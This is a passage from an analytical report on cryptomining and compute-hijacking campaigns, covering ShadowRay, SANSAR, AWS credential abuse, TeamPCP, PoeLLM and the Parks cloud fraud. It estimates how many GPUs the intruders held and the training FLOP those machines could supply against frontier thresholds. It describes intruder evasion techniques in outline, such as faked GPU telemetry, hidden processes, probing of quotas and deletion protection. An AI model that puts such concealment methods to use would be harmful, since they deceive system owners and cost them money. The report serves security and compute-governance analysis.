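Lumelsky and Elbaz include a breakdown of the cluster's hardware as an image. In their text, they quote only the annual price from it and give no number of GPUs, so the text can't be used to check this estimate. The only measurement they report for the cluster is of CPU usage, which was 100% on 60% of the cluster, or what would be at least 600 nodes. The group's software was designed to take about 60% of a cluster's resources, as Wiz also notes, so these nodes may well have been the ones running the miner.

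The cluster that Oligo singled out for its size in the second campaign also provides a check on the 2024 valuation of a billion dollars. If that total was spread over 200 to 900 clusters, the average cluster in the first campaign was worth $1.1 million to $5 million, about as much as that large cluster. The 2024 clusters may have had more GPUs and fewer nodes, but the valuation was more likely too high or included machines that nobody had hijacked.

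### What a mining-pool ranking can prove

Oligo also found the intruders' accounts on the public leaderboards of mining pools. A pool ranks its members by hash rate, the number of guesses their machines make per second. The size of the GPU fleet needed for a high rank depends on the currency and on who else is in the pool.

In the first campaign, one of the intruders' accounts ranked 148th out of 3,216 in a mining pool for the cryptocurrency Zephyr, which put it in the top 5%. Zephyr, like Monero, is mined mainly on CPUs, so the rank is evidence of how much CPU power the intruders had, but not of how many GPUs they controlled.

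The account's rank means that at least 147 pool members had as much mining power or more, so its share could not have exceeded 1/148 of the pool's total, or about 0.7%. The 1,160 top-price machines implied by the valuation would together have had tens of thousands of CPU cores. If they had all been mining for this account, it would probably have ranked much higher.

This is only weak evidence against a large fleet, because the intruders may have split their machines among several accounts and currencies. Oligo also found NBMiner, a GPU mining program, on some of the machines, and its mining would not appear on a Zephyr leaderboard.

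In the first phase of the 2025 campaign, the group mined Monero and received regular payouts, which again points mainly to CPUs. After moving to GitHub, the group reached first place among more than 100 miners in a new pool. Lumelsky and Elbaz don't name the pool when they discuss the ranking, but elsewhere they list a pool for Zano, a currency mined on GPUs, among the traces of this phase. If that was the pool, the ranking reflected GPU power.

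First place in such a small pool does not prove that the fleet was large. The leader must have at least the average hash rate, which in a pool of 100 members is 1% of the total. If the other members were hobbyists with a few GPUs each, a few dozen GPUs might have been enough to lead.

The account's hash rate would be far more informative than its rank. Dividing it by the rate of one A100 mining the same currency would give an estimate of how many A100s the intruders would have needed. Lumelsky and Elbaz say the hash rate kept rising until they reported the group to GitHub, but they don't give a number in their text.

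### SANSAR, October 2026

Intruders were still entering exposed Ray clusters a year later. In late October 2026, Elastic Security Labs observed a mining operation, which it tracks as REF3364, using a set of programs called SANSAR. The operators got in through an exposed part of Ray that accepts jobs. One of their early commands listed the machine's GPUs and sent the list to an outside server, according to The Hacker News. The operators therefore knew what hardware they had gained, but no public count of the fleet's GPUs has emerged.

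SANSAR has separate miners for CPUs and GPUs, and its main program chooses which to run. This makes it clearer than in the earlier campaigns that the operators intended to use GPUs, but it doesn't show how many of the machines had them.

SANSAR's altered NVIDIA library always reports GPU use as 0%. It also reports a random temperature between 36 and 46 °C and a random power draw between 100 and 200 watts, well below what a data-centre GPU uses at full load.

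Other parts of the toolkit help the operators keep control of a machine for longer. One hides the mining programs from the administrator and reloads each time the machine restarts. A fleet built with such tools could last longer than one whose miners openly used every CPU. However, Elastic's observation dates only from late October and doesn't show how long the operation had been running before then.

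### GPU counts and durations

| Fleet | GPUs observed | GPUs inferred | Ceiling on GPUs | Directly observed duration | Longest duration suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay, 2023–24 | A6000s, number not given | At least about 400 | About 9,300 H100s (loose) | At most 39 days | About 7 months |
| ShadowRay 2.0, whole campaign | A100s, number not given | No basis for an estimate | None | About 2 weeks | About 14 months |
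| ShadowRay 2.0, cluster of over 1,000 nodes | No number given | Few or none | About 150, if A100s | Not reported | Not reported |
| SANSAR, 2026 | No public count | No basis for an estimate | None | Late October 2026 | Unknown |

The durations cover whole campaigns, and the intruders may have controlled individual machines for much less time. The 9,300 GPUs and the seven months are also separate upper figures. Oligo based its valuation on clusters it saw in the last few weeks of the campaign, so there is no evidence that the intruders had held that much hardware since September 2023.

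## How much did mass compromises of cloud accounts and servers add?

Other large hijackings add tens of thousands of servers to the record, but none has a confirmed GPU count. The biggest totals come from web servers, which rarely need a GPU, and it is unclear how many GPUs the intruders who sought them obtained. The best check on scale is a fraud case with an unpaid bill of $3.5 million, enough to rent about 150 A100s, or about 1,100 much weaker GPUs, for eight months.

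### Amazon's November 2025 campaign

An intruder with a stolen access key to a cloud account can rent new machines in the owner's name, including ones with GPUs. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* describes a campaign of this kind that began on 2 November 2025. The intruders used credentials with nearly full administrator rights against multiple customers.

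The intruders first looked up each account's quotas, Amazon's limits on how much a customer may run at once. They then sent trial requests to test their permissions without starting a machine or adding to the bill. They had miners running within ten minutes of getting in.

In the attack that AWS describes in most detail, the intruder created 14 auto scaling groups. An auto scaling group is a standing order for machines, which Amazon tries to keep filled. Each of these groups asked for 20 machines at first and had a maximum size of 999:

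14 × 20 = 280 machines requested at first

14 × 999 = 13,986 machines at the maximum

The groups that used discounted spot machines requested types with GPUs or other AI chips. The list included the p4d, which has eight A100s, and older, cheaper GPU machines. The groups that paid the standard rate requested ordinary machines without GPUs.

AWS doesn't say how many groups were of each kind, but at least one must have been for ordinary machines. If each of the other 13 had received its first 20 machines, and all of those machines were p4ds, the intruder would have had 2,080 A100s. At the maximum of 999 machines per group, the total would have been about 104,000.

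Both figures are upper limits on what the groups could supply, and the second is highly unrealistic. The maximum is only a setting, so entering 999 doesn't mean that 999 machines will run. A group stays at its initial size unless someone changes the request or sets a rule for expanding it, and Amazon won't start more machines than the account's quota allows.

Amazon measures these quotas in virtual CPUs and counts one p4d as 96. An account with a quota of 192 for that family of machines could therefore run only two p4ds (16 A100s), whether the intruder asked for 20 or 999. Running 20 would take a quota of 1,920, and 999 would take almost 96,000. New accounts often start with a quota of zero for the most powerful GPU machines, so an intruder may have got no A100s from a victim who had never trained a model, and credentials from a company that trains models would be much more useful.

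The intruder's behaviour also suggests that quotas were the real limit. After using up what the auto scaling groups could provide, they launched more machines one by one to consume the rest of the quota. The spot groups were further limited by a setting that favoured machine types with plenty of spare capacity, which probably meant older GPUs more often than A100s.

The intruders also mined in containers on Fargate, an AWS service that runs packaged programs without the customer having to manage a server. In some attacks they created more than 50 container clusters. In AWS's example, the intruder requested ten copies of the miner with 16 virtual CPUs each, so 50 such clusters would have had 8,000 virtual CPUs. Fargate doesn't offer GPUs, and the mining script was written to use every processor core, so the mining that AWS documents most fully ran on CPUs.

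The miner's container image was downloaded more than 100,000 times from a public library, but that isn't a count of machines. A single attack that ran ten copies on each of 50 clusters could account for 500 downloads, so about 200 such attacks would be enough to reach 100,000. A copy that crashed and restarted might also download the image again.

AWS gives no total for accounts or machines, and doesn't say how long the intruders typically kept an account. They tried to stay longer by switching on a setting that protects machines from deletion. Owners then had to switch it off before deleting each machine, and automatic clean-up tools could fail. This would only briefly delay an owner who had noticed the intrusion.

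### TeamPCP's 60,000 web servers

TeamPCP, the group that also attacked Ray clusters, has the largest server count of any campaign in this comparison. Morag (2026), in *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape*, repeats other researchers' finding that the group compromised at least 60,000 servers. The evidence collected by Morag's employer, the security firm Flare, covers far fewer servers.

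The 60,000 figure comes from a page of running totals that researchers read on the intruders' control server, which had mistakenly been left open to the internet. Underhill's *59K Servers Hacked in 48 Hours* (2025) reports that the totals showed 59,128 successful break-ins among more than 91,000 targets in roughly 33 hours. Red Hot Cyber's *Massive Cloud Cyberespionage* (2025) credits the discovery to the Beelzebub Research Team.

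The figure the researchers observed came from the intruders' software, which probably recorded a success when a target ran a harmless test command and returned the result. That would show that the server was compromised, but not that TeamPCP went on to control it.

The success rate of 64.6% is also surprisingly high. Two other operations exploited the same weakness, React2Shell, with far smaller results. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes one that scanned millions of targets and confirmed a little over 900 break-ins, or fewer than one in a thousand. Cisco's security research group, Talos, found at least 766 compromised machines in the other.

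A well-chosen list of targets could explain much of the gap. Underhill describes the 91,000 targets as servers already known to run Next.js, the website-building software that the attack exploited. But Red Hot Cyber reports that the control server handed out targets in a mode called "random_ips", with no apparent selection. It is implausible that two-thirds of randomly chosen internet addresses were running vulnerable Next.js servers, so either the list was less random than the mode's name suggests, or the counter included things that weren't separate servers.

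Even if the count is right, it adds little to an estimate of hijacked GPUs, because Next.js servers deliver web pages, which is work for CPUs. TeamPCP mainly wanted the passwords and cloud keys stored on the servers, and it also used the servers to relay its internet traffic and scan for new victims.

Flare's direct evidence of mining is much smaller in scale. Morag identified 185 compromised servers that the group had entered through Docker, a program for running containers. Most were running an identical container that the intruders had installed. The group's mining account showed 15 workers, the pool's term for separately listed mining machines, and earned little. The group may have used more than 15 machines, since several can share one worker name and it may have had other accounts. But the mining program was XMRig, which again suggests that the mining ran on CPUs rather than GPUs.

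TeamPCP was more likely to gain GPUs by attacking Ray dashboards than from the web servers it hijacked. Morag found that the group's software could search for open dashboards and submit jobs to them, but did not report how many Ray clusters it compromised.

The campaign's growth didn't last either. Activity on Flare's decoy servers peaked around 25 December 2025 and then largely stopped. Red Hot Cyber calculated that TeamPCP could reach 1.2 million servers within a month if it kept up its initial pace.

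An intruder may hold one of these servers only briefly and may share it with other intruders. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (JPCERT/CC, 2026) describes an incident in Japan in which several attackers broke into the same server within days of the weakness becoming public on 3 December 2025. One installed XMRig at 12:24 on 7 December. Less than ten hours later, the owner learned of the intrusion from a user, after someone had defaced the website.

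### The claim of 500,000 systems

In March 2026, TeamPCP was linked to a much larger number of machines. The group had inserted password-stealing code into several popular programming tools, including LiteLLM, which connects applications to AI models from different companies. Developers who used the tools infected their own systems. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that the attackers were believed to have taken data from "500,000 infected machines", and named the malware archive vx-underground as one source for that claim.

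Other accounts describe the same number as a count of data thefts. BleepingComputer's sources reported about 500,000, many of them duplicates, according to a copy of its article on Fixed Intel, but BleepingComputer couldn't confirm the figure.

The best check is the security firm CloudSEK's August analysis of data the intruders had collected. The data contained about 434,000 captured files and theft events, linked to more than 2,500 organisations that may have been exposed. The Hacker News (2026) reports that neither total is a count of victims. CloudSEK said one captured file corresponds roughly to one run of an automated job, but the firm had not removed duplicates.

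Most of those jobs ran on build systems, which test and package a company's software whenever a programmer changes it. A build system typically starts a temporary machine for each job and deletes it minutes later. One company could therefore produce hundreds of files without having hundreds of machines.

The numbers fit that explanation. *Team PCP Stole 78,330 Secrets From 2,186 Organizations* (Kurmi, 2026), which analyses the same data, found that the thefts took place over five days. The 434,000 files spread across 2,186 organisations average about 200 each, or 40 a day, which is normal for a company with a few dozen programmers.

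The claim of 500,000 systems therefore shouldn't be used to estimate the size of TeamPCP's fleet, even as an upper limit. It isn't a count of machines, and an attacker stealing a password needs control of a machine only long enough to copy it. Unit 42 says the attacks also left backdoors for moving through clusters, so the group may have kept control of some systems, but the 434,000 files don't show how many.

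For hijacking GPUs, the stolen credentials matter more than the machines they came from. Kurmi found that 320 organisations had lost access keys for Amazon's cloud, which are the kind of credential an intruder needs for an attack like the one in November 2025. The FBI warned in July 2026 that criminals were likely to use credentials from the TeamPCP thefts long after the break-ins. At least one cloud intrusion had already followed. CERT-EU, which handles cyberattacks on EU institutions, concluded with high confidence that intruders had used the campaign to enter a European Commission account at Amazon. They took about 92 gigabytes of data, and there is no indication in The Hacker News's account that they rented GPUs.

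### PoeLLM and 8220 Gang

The PoeLLM botnet, a network of hijacked machines controlled by one operator, seems a more likely source of GPUs because many of its victims were running AI software.

*PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Black Lotus Labs, the security research group of the telecommunications company Lumen, has traced more than 3,400 compromised servers since April 2026. That total accumulated over about six months, so the operator may have controlled fewer servers on any one day, although the botnet was still growing in October.

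*Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most victims appeared to be running LiteLLM, Ollama or similar programs. Ollama runs AI models on the server itself, which is much faster with a GPU but possible without one. LiteLLM only passes requests to models that run elsewhere, so a small CPU machine is enough. Several hundred more victims were running Gotenberg, a PDF converter, or Gitea, a tool for storing program code, and neither needs a GPU.

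From May, the intruder mostly scanned the internet for the standard network ports of Gotenberg and LiteLLM, which suggests that LiteLLM servers outnumbered Ollama servers. Neither article breaks down the victims by program, so this evidence is indirect, but it makes it unlikely that most of the 3,400 servers had GPUs.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*, the mining programs were XMRig and Iron, which connected to Kryptex, a Russian mining service. Contact with Kryptex was the main thing the first 900 victims had in common, so mining was evidently widespread. The presence of XMRig suggests that CPUs did much of the mining.

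Ryan English, an engineer at Black Lotus Labs, told Kapko that the operator had built "a private army of AI-enabled proxies", meaning servers that could relay attacks and give the operator access to the victims' AI models. An intruder can misuse LiteLLM to reach such models without obtaining any GPUs, because the models run on another company's hardware.

The 8220 Gang, one of the two groups that Trend Micro saw fighting over the same cloud machine, built a botnet about nine times as large. The security firm SentinelOne estimated that it had roughly 30,000 hosts in July 2022, up from about 2,000 a year earlier. The group infected poorly secured Linux cloud servers to mine Monero, so the count again mostly indicates CPU power. Rivals were taking machines from the group, so it probably didn't hold all 30,000 for long.

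### Intruders who looked for GPUs

A few campaigns targeted machines for their GPUs. In 2026, Microsoft reported on intrusions aimed at high-performance GPU machines, and Censys described attacks on ComfyUI servers with a similar aim. The ComfyUI intruders' GPU miner, lolMiner, is better evidence of GPU use than anything in the TeamPCP or 8220 cases. ComfyUI is very slow without a GPU, so most of the exposed servers probably had one. But many people run it on a single gaming card, so a hijacked ComfyUI server is likely to add far less computing power than an eight-GPU machine in a data centre.

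Google found in September 2026 that intruders had also used their victims' cloud accounts to run an open-weight AI model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Running a model needs much less hardware than training one, because answering a question can require processing only a few thousand tokens, while training requires trillions. Many open-weight models fit on one machine with eight GPUs or fewer.

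One intruder in Google's findings also sought larger GPU quotas. If the provider agrees to such a request, a hijacked account can supply more GPUs than its original quota allowed. But an unexpected request for expensive machines could alert the provider or the account's owner.

### A $3.5 million bill as a check on scale

Court records can help where investigators have published no machine count, because prosecutors have to establish the financial loss. Charles Parks, the defendant in *US v. Charles Parks*, pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2024. He admitted cheating two cloud providers out of $3.5 million of computing, which he used to mine cryptocurrency between January and August 2021.

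Parks committed fraud by opening accounts under false pretences and not paying for them. He didn't take over anybody else's machines. His case is useful because, like someone with a stolen account, he had to run as many machines as possible before the provider stopped him. He persuaded the providers to raise his limits and postpone his bills.

One of the currencies he mined was Ether, which miners produced mainly on GPUs at the time. Suppose he spent all the money on A100s. Amazon's p4d machine then had a list price of about $33 an hour, or $4.10 per GPU:

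$3.5 million ÷ $4.10 ≈ 854,000 GPU-hours

Over the 243 days (5,832 hours) from January to August, this would be an average of about 146 A100s running continuously. The same money would have paid for an average of about 1,130 of Amazon's cheapest machines with a T4, a much weaker GPU, at about $0.53 an hour each.

Parks could have had more GPUs at busy times and fewer at others. He also mined Monero, so part of the bill may have been for CPUs. The estimate is an inferred range for the average size of his fleet, not an upper limit on what a more successful fraudster or intruder could do.

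The cost makes the theoretical maximum in the Amazon campaign look highly implausible. At 2021 prices with the 46% spot discount that Sarı found in 2026, 104,000 A100s would cost about $230,000 an hour. After about 15 hours, the victim would owe as much as Parks. Even the 2,080 A100s in the most generous reading of the first request would cost about $110,000 a day, and a provider or customer would probably notice that within days.

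### The 64,000 Bitcoin miners

The largest hijacking by number of specialised mining machines involved no GPUs. In November 2026, intruders reportedly redirected about 64,000 Bitcoin miners to OCEAN, a mining pool. Smith (2026) reports in *64,000 Bitcoin Miners Redirected to OCEAN, but No Block Found* that the intruders did not find a block, the batch of transactions that earns a Bitcoin reward. Luxor, a mining company involved in the incident, says it contained the problem, but the full scale remains unclear.

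A Bitcoin miner in this sense is a machine built around application-specific chips (ASICs). Their circuits calculate one function, SHA-256, extremely quickly, but cannot do the decimal arithmetic needed to train a neural network, whatever software they run. The 64,000 machines therefore add nothing to the GPU total, even if the reported number is correct.

The incident shows that someone can redirect tens of thousands of machines at once by attacking the system that manages them. Attackers have also redirected machines through Ray dashboards and cloud accounts, but fewer at a time in the cases recorded so far.

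### Machine counts and durations

The counts below come from different years and measure different things, and some servers may appear in more than one campaign, so the counts can't be meaningfully added together. The GPU column gives what is publicly known about the machines the intruders controlled.

| Case | Machines | Grade of the count | GPUs | Duration | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
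| Amazon accounts, one attack | 280 requested at first; maximum setting 13,986 | Ceiling | Sought, number unknown; at most 2,080 A100s from the first request | Campaign began 2 November 2025; time per account unknown | AWS |
| TeamPCP, web servers | 59,128 compromised | Observed on the intruders' own counter | Probably few | About 33 hours | Beelzebub Research Team |
| TeamPCP, Docker servers | 185 compromised | Observed | Unknown | December 2025 | Flare |
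| TeamPCP, software tools | No machine count; about 434,000 files and theft events | None for machines | Unknown | 5 days in March 2026 | CloudSEK |
| PoeLLM | Over 3,400 compromised | Observed, cumulative | Some likely, number unknown | April to October 2026, still growing | Black Lotus Labs |
| 8220 Gang | About 30,000 infected | Observed | Probably few | Grew over about a year to July 2022 | SentinelOne |
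| ComfyUI servers | Not established | None | Probably most machines had one | 2026, length unknown | No reliable count |
| Charles Parks (fraud) | Not established | Inferred from the bill, for GPUs only | Average of about 146 A100s or 1,130 T4s | 8 months in 2021 | Calculated from the $3.5 million bill |
| Bitcoin miners | About 64,000 redirected | Reported, full scale unclear | None | November 2026, length unknown | Reported by Smith |

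## What do the hijacked fleets come to in FLOP?

Central estimates for the documented fleets range from about 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP, at most a tenth of what a frontier run needs. On an extreme reading of the first ShadowRay campaign, the intruders had 9,300 H100s for seven months and could have done about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly three times what GPT-4 took to train. There is little reason to believe this reading, but the published facts don't rule it out.

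Unless stated otherwise, the totals here assume dense 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation. Under these assumptions, an H100 does about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, an A100 1.1 × 10^19 and an A6000 5.3 × 10^18.

The totals leave out the losses from training on scattered machines, which would make all of them smaller.

### The totals side by side

Four cases have enough published detail to estimate their total FLOP. In the last two columns, the first factor is for the central estimate and the second is for the high estimate.

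| Case | GPUs (low; central; high) | Duration | Low FLOP | Central FLOP | High FLOP | Grade of evidence | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowRay, 2023–24 | 400 A6000s; 2,000 A100s; 9,300 H100s | 39 days; 39 days; 7 months | 8.3 × 10^22 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 6.8 × 10^25 | Inferred; high figure is a loose ceiling | Short by 12; over by 6.8 | Short by 120; short by 1.5 |
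| ShadowRay 2.0, cluster of over 1,000 nodes | None; 130 A100s; 130 A100s | 1 week (central); 1 year (high) | 0 | 9.8 × 10^21 | 5.1 × 10^23 | Ceiling on GPUs, assumed durations | Short by 1,000; short by 20 | Short by 10,000; short by 200 |
| Amazon accounts, one attack | None; 160 A100s; 7,992 A100s | 1 day | 0 | 1.7 × 10^21 | 8.6 × 10^22 | Ceiling on GPUs, assumed duration | Short by 5,800; short by 120 | Short by 58,000; short by 1,200 |
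| Charles Parks (fraud) | 73 A100s; 146 A100s; 1,130 T4s | 8 months | 1.9 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^23 | 6.2 × 10^23 | Inferred from the bill | Short by 26; short by 16 | Short by 260; short by 160 |

The central figure of 2,000 A100s for the first ShadowRay campaign is a judgement. It is close to the geometric mean of the rough minimum, 400 GPUs, and the loose ceiling, 9,300. It would mean 2 to 10 GPUs per cluster if there were 200 to 900 clusters. The A100 is a compromise between the A6000s that Oligo's researchers saw and the H100s that Oligo's valuation of the fleet implies.

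Parks is the only person in the table who didn't take over anyone else's machines, but his total is the best supported. The low figure assumes that half the $3.5 million went on CPUs, and the high figure assumes that he used T4s, which peak at about 65 trillion FLOP/s each. T4s are much slower than A100s but provided more computation per dollar at 2021 prices.

ShadowRay 2.0 as a whole, SANSAR, PoeLLM and the ComfyUI attacks have no usable GPU counts, so they have no totals.

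### The cluster worth $4 million a year

Oligo's researchers valued the largest cluster in ShadowRay 2.0 at up to $4 million a year. Suppose that the owner spent all of it on A100s at $3.50 an hour, the middle of the price range that Lumelsky and Elbaz give:

$4 million ÷ (8,760 hours × $3.50) ≈ 130 A100s

130 × (312 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 604,800 seconds ≈ 9.8 × 10^21 FLOP in a week

A full year would come to 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Both figures are high estimates, because a cluster with so many nodes at that price probably consisted almost entirely of CPU machines. Even at that rate, the cluster would have needed almost 20 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

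Nobody has published how long the intruders held this cluster. A week is roughly the time between the group's move to GitHub on 10 November 2025 and Oligo's report on 18 November, and a year is only the period the valuation covers.

Other Ray clusters provide better evidence of how long the group could keep its access. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2026), in *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0*, describe reverse shells, connections that let an intruder run commands on a machine remotely. Two of these, opened on 21 and 26 September 2025, were still active on 2 November. The older one had lasted 42 days, compared with the 22 hours that the researchers had reported for a reverse shell in their first account of the campaign.

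In 42 days, 130 A100s could do 5.9 × 10^22 FLOP. An open connection shows that the intruders still had access, but they may not have used the machine's GPUs the whole time.

Lumelsky and Elbaz also found that the group controlled its own servers and web domains from 26 July to 25 December 2025. If it had held the cluster for all 152 days, the total would have been 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The smallest frontier run needed almost 50 times as much.

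These figures also assume that the intruders used every GPU. With the 60% limit in their software, they would have used only 78 of the 130 A100s. The total would then be 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP in a week or 3.1 × 10^23 in a year.

### The 999 machines that Amazon probably never supplied

Each of the 14 groups of machines that the intruder set up in AWS's example had a maximum size of 999. If Amazon had filled one group with p4ds, which have eight A100s each:

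999 × 8 = 7,992 A100s

7,992 × (312 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP in a day

This fleet would reach 10^25 FLOP in 116 days and 10^26 in a little over three years.

A 116-day run is very hard to believe because of the bill it would run up. At about $22 an hour for a p4d, the price after AWS's June 2025 cut, less a 46% spot discount, 999 machines would cost about $285,000 a day and $33 million by the time they reached 10^25 FLOP. That total is more than nine times what Parks owed after eight months.

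Using more machines would shorten the run without making it cheaper. If Amazon had filled 13 groups to the maximum, the resulting 104,000 A100s would have reached 10^25 FLOP in nine days, still at a cost of about $33 million. The shorter run would have left less time for the intruder to be caught, but it would have cost the account owner $3.7 million a day.

The group's first request was for 20 machines. If Amazon had supplied them all as p4ds, the intruder would have had 160 A100s, providing 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP a day. An account whose quota allowed two p4ds would have provided a tenth of that and taken almost 160 years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

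Amazon could also have filled the order with slower chips. The intruder's list included the p3, whose largest ordinary version has eight V100s. NVIDIA lists the V100 at 125 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so 999 of these machines would do 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP a day, 40% of the p4d figure. The list also included the inf1, whose chips run finished models and would have been of little use for training.

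### The billion-dollar valuation at its most extreme

The ceiling of 9,300 H100s comes from treating Oligo Security's billion-dollar valuation as a year's rent for Amazon's most expensive GPU machines. If the intruders had held them all for seven months, or about 213 days:

9,300 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 × 18.4 million seconds ≈ 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The fleet would have passed 10^25 FLOP after 32 days. After seven months, it would have been about two-thirds of the way to 10^26.

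The number of GPUs carries this result. With H100s for the full seven months, about 1,370 would be enough to reach 10^25 FLOP, so the valuation could be almost seven times too high and the fleet would still pass the mark. A more accurate figure for the time or the chip would not be enough on its own:

| Change to the extreme case | Total FLOP | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None (9,300 H100s for seven months) | 6.8 × 10^25 | |
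| 400 GPUs | 2.9 × 10^24 | 23 times lower |
| A6000s | 1.1 × 10^25 | 6.4 times lower |
| 39 days | 1.2 × 10^25 | 5.5 times lower |
| A100s | 2.1 × 10^25 | 3.2 times lower |
| About a third of the machines held at once | 2.2 × 10^25 | 3.1 times lower |
| 15% utilisation | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.7 times lower |
| 60% of each machine's capacity | 4.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 times lower |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2 times higher |

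Only the first change takes the total below 10^25 FLOP by itself, but several of the others probably apply together. Over 39 days, 9,300 A6000s would have done 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.2 × 10^24 at 60% of capacity. The lower figure is less than an eighth of what a frontier run needs, even with the number of GPUs still taken from the valuation.

The period was probably shorter, because the valuation covers only clusters seen in the last few weeks of the campaign. The 60% cap is less certain here because it comes from the 2025 campaign, and the earlier intruders may have used everything they could get.

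The "about a third" in the table comes from a different campaign. Intruders' lists of infected machines often include ones they no longer control. Darktrace's *How Attackers Abuse the Chinese Nezha Monitoring Tool* describes a group whose control panel was publicly accessible. The panel listed 141 infected servers, of which 45 were still online. More had been online earlier, so the most the group held at once was between 45 and 141. Oligo's "hundreds" of clusters may include a similar share that the intruders had lost, but nobody has published the figure.

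### Which input is the most uncertain?

The total is proportional to every input in the formula, so doubling the GPUs, the days or the utilisation doubles it, but some inputs are less certain than others. Utilisation is plausibly anywhere from 15% to 50%, a factor of about three. In the first ShadowRay campaign, the uncertainty in the time and the chip is about twice as large, but the number of GPUs could be anywhere from 400 to 9,300, a factor of 23.

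The GPU count is even less certain in the other two hijackings. The large Ray cluster may have had no GPUs, and the Amazon intruder could have had anywhere from zero to the 104,000 that the settings allowed.

The number of GPUs Parks used is also uncertain, but the FLOP totals for the two estimates, 146 A100s or 1,130 T4s, differ by a factor of only 1.6. His bill limits how much computing he could have had, whichever chips he chose, so the most reliable totals come from cases with a known bill.

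The same logic applies to the A6000 row in the table. Replacing 9,300 H100s with 9,300 A6000s also assumes that the billion-dollar valuation was too high, because the same money would rent more of the cheaper chips. A billion dollars a year would rent 28,500 to 38,100 A100s, which could do between 6.5 × 10^25 and 8.8 × 10^25 FLOP in seven months, close to the H100 figure.

The total could be even higher if the GPUs were A6000s. If they rented for less than about $1.30 an hour, a billion dollars a year would pay for more than 88,000 of them, enough to pass 10^26 FLOP in seven months. But the 200 to 900 clusters would then have to average roughly 100 to 440 GPUs each. With H100s, the average would be only 10 to 47, which is much more plausible for companies and universities.

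Oligo's billion-dollar figure is based on March 2024 prices. AWS (2025) later lowered the price of its H100 machines, so dividing the figure by the new price would wrongly give about 16,900 H100s and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

Training in 8-bit could also take the extreme case past 10^26 FLOP, because NVIDIA's H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic. An intruder with H100s might well be able to train this way, though probably at lower utilisation. The A100 and A6000 don't support this 8-bit format, so their totals would stay the same.

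### Why the campaigns can't be added together

The four central estimates add up to about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, an eighth of the compute used in the smallest frontier run. The high estimates add up to 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, almost all of it from the extreme reading of the first ShadowRay campaign.

But nobody ever controlled all these machines at once. Parks stopped in August 2021, two years before the earliest sign of ShadowRay, and Oligo attributed the second ShadowRay campaign to new attackers. To train one model, intruders would need the GPUs at the same time, or at least have to save the partly trained model and move it to new machines as they lost access to the old ones.

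Adding the campaigns can also count the same hardware twice, because rival groups fought over the same Ray clusters.

ShadowRay 2.0 and the TeamPCP attacks are a partial exception, because the same people may have carried out both. In August 2026, Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded that TeamPCP was responsible for ShadowRay 2.0, whose operators they had previously known only as IronErn440. GitLab's records show that the account hosting the campaign's malware logged in from an internet address that hijacked Ray clusters also connected to.

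A second address links the Ray hijackings to TeamPCP. Hijacked clusters were connecting to it in September 2025, and Morag found it on 182 of the 185 Docker servers he traced to the group that winter. Lumelsky and Elbaz can't tell whether IronErn440 changed its name, shared members with TeamPCP or worked closely with it.

Combining the two campaigns adds little computing power. If the group had held the large Ray cluster and all 185 Docker servers at once, with an A100 in each Docker server, it would have had 315 A100s. Assuming an A100 in each Docker server is very generous, because the known miner on those machines ran on CPUs. In 42 days, those GPUs could do 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-seventieth of a frontier run. The attacks also peaked at different times. Every reverse shell on one hijacked Ray cluster closed on 2 November, while the Docker campaign peaked in late December.

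### How firm are the gaps?

Every recorded fleet falls short of the largest known training run under all of these assumptions. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than seven times the extreme ShadowRay total. Even with 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, the 9,300 H100s would reach only 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of the Grok 4 figure.

The gap to 10^26 FLOP is less certain, because 8-bit arithmetic or a large number of cheap GPUs could close it in the extreme case, but only if the full billion-dollar valuation and the full seven months also hold. The evidence for both is poor. The central estimate for the same campaign is about 1/120 of 10^26 FLOP.

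Whether a hijacked fleet could have reached 10^25 FLOP depends on the first ShadowRay campaign. Its central estimate is about a twelfth of that. At the top of Epoch AI's tenfold band for ambiguous estimates, the total would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. At the top of its 31-fold band for guesswork, it would be 2.6 × 10^25. The campaign probably didn't have the computing power for a frontier training run, but too little is documented to rule it out.

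It is much more certain that the large Ray cluster and the Parks fraud were too small to train a frontier model. Both fall short by a factor of at least 16 even at their high estimates, because the cluster's rental value and the Parks bill limit how many GPUs each could have involved.

For fleets with a server count but no GPU count, we can estimate how many GPUs the servers would have needed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a month takes about 30,900 A100s. To supply that many, more than half of the 59,128 web servers that TeamPCP's software counted would each have needed one, as would all of the 8220 Gang's roughly 30,000 hosts. PoeLLM's 3,400 servers, which Tom's Hardware describes as mostly running AI services, would have needed an average of one and a half A100s each to reach the same total in six months. These GPU counts are implausible for botnets that mined mainly on CPUs.

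ShadowRay 2.0 as a whole is harder to dismiss, because it targeted AI clusters and Oligo has not published how many the intruders held. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 42 days, the time one reverse shell stayed open, would take about 22,100 A100s. If each server had eight, they would fit in 1.2% of the 230,000 exposed servers. But at $3.50 an hour each, they would cost $677 million a year, so the intruders would have needed about 170 clusters as valuable as the one Oligo singled out, all consisting entirely of A100s.

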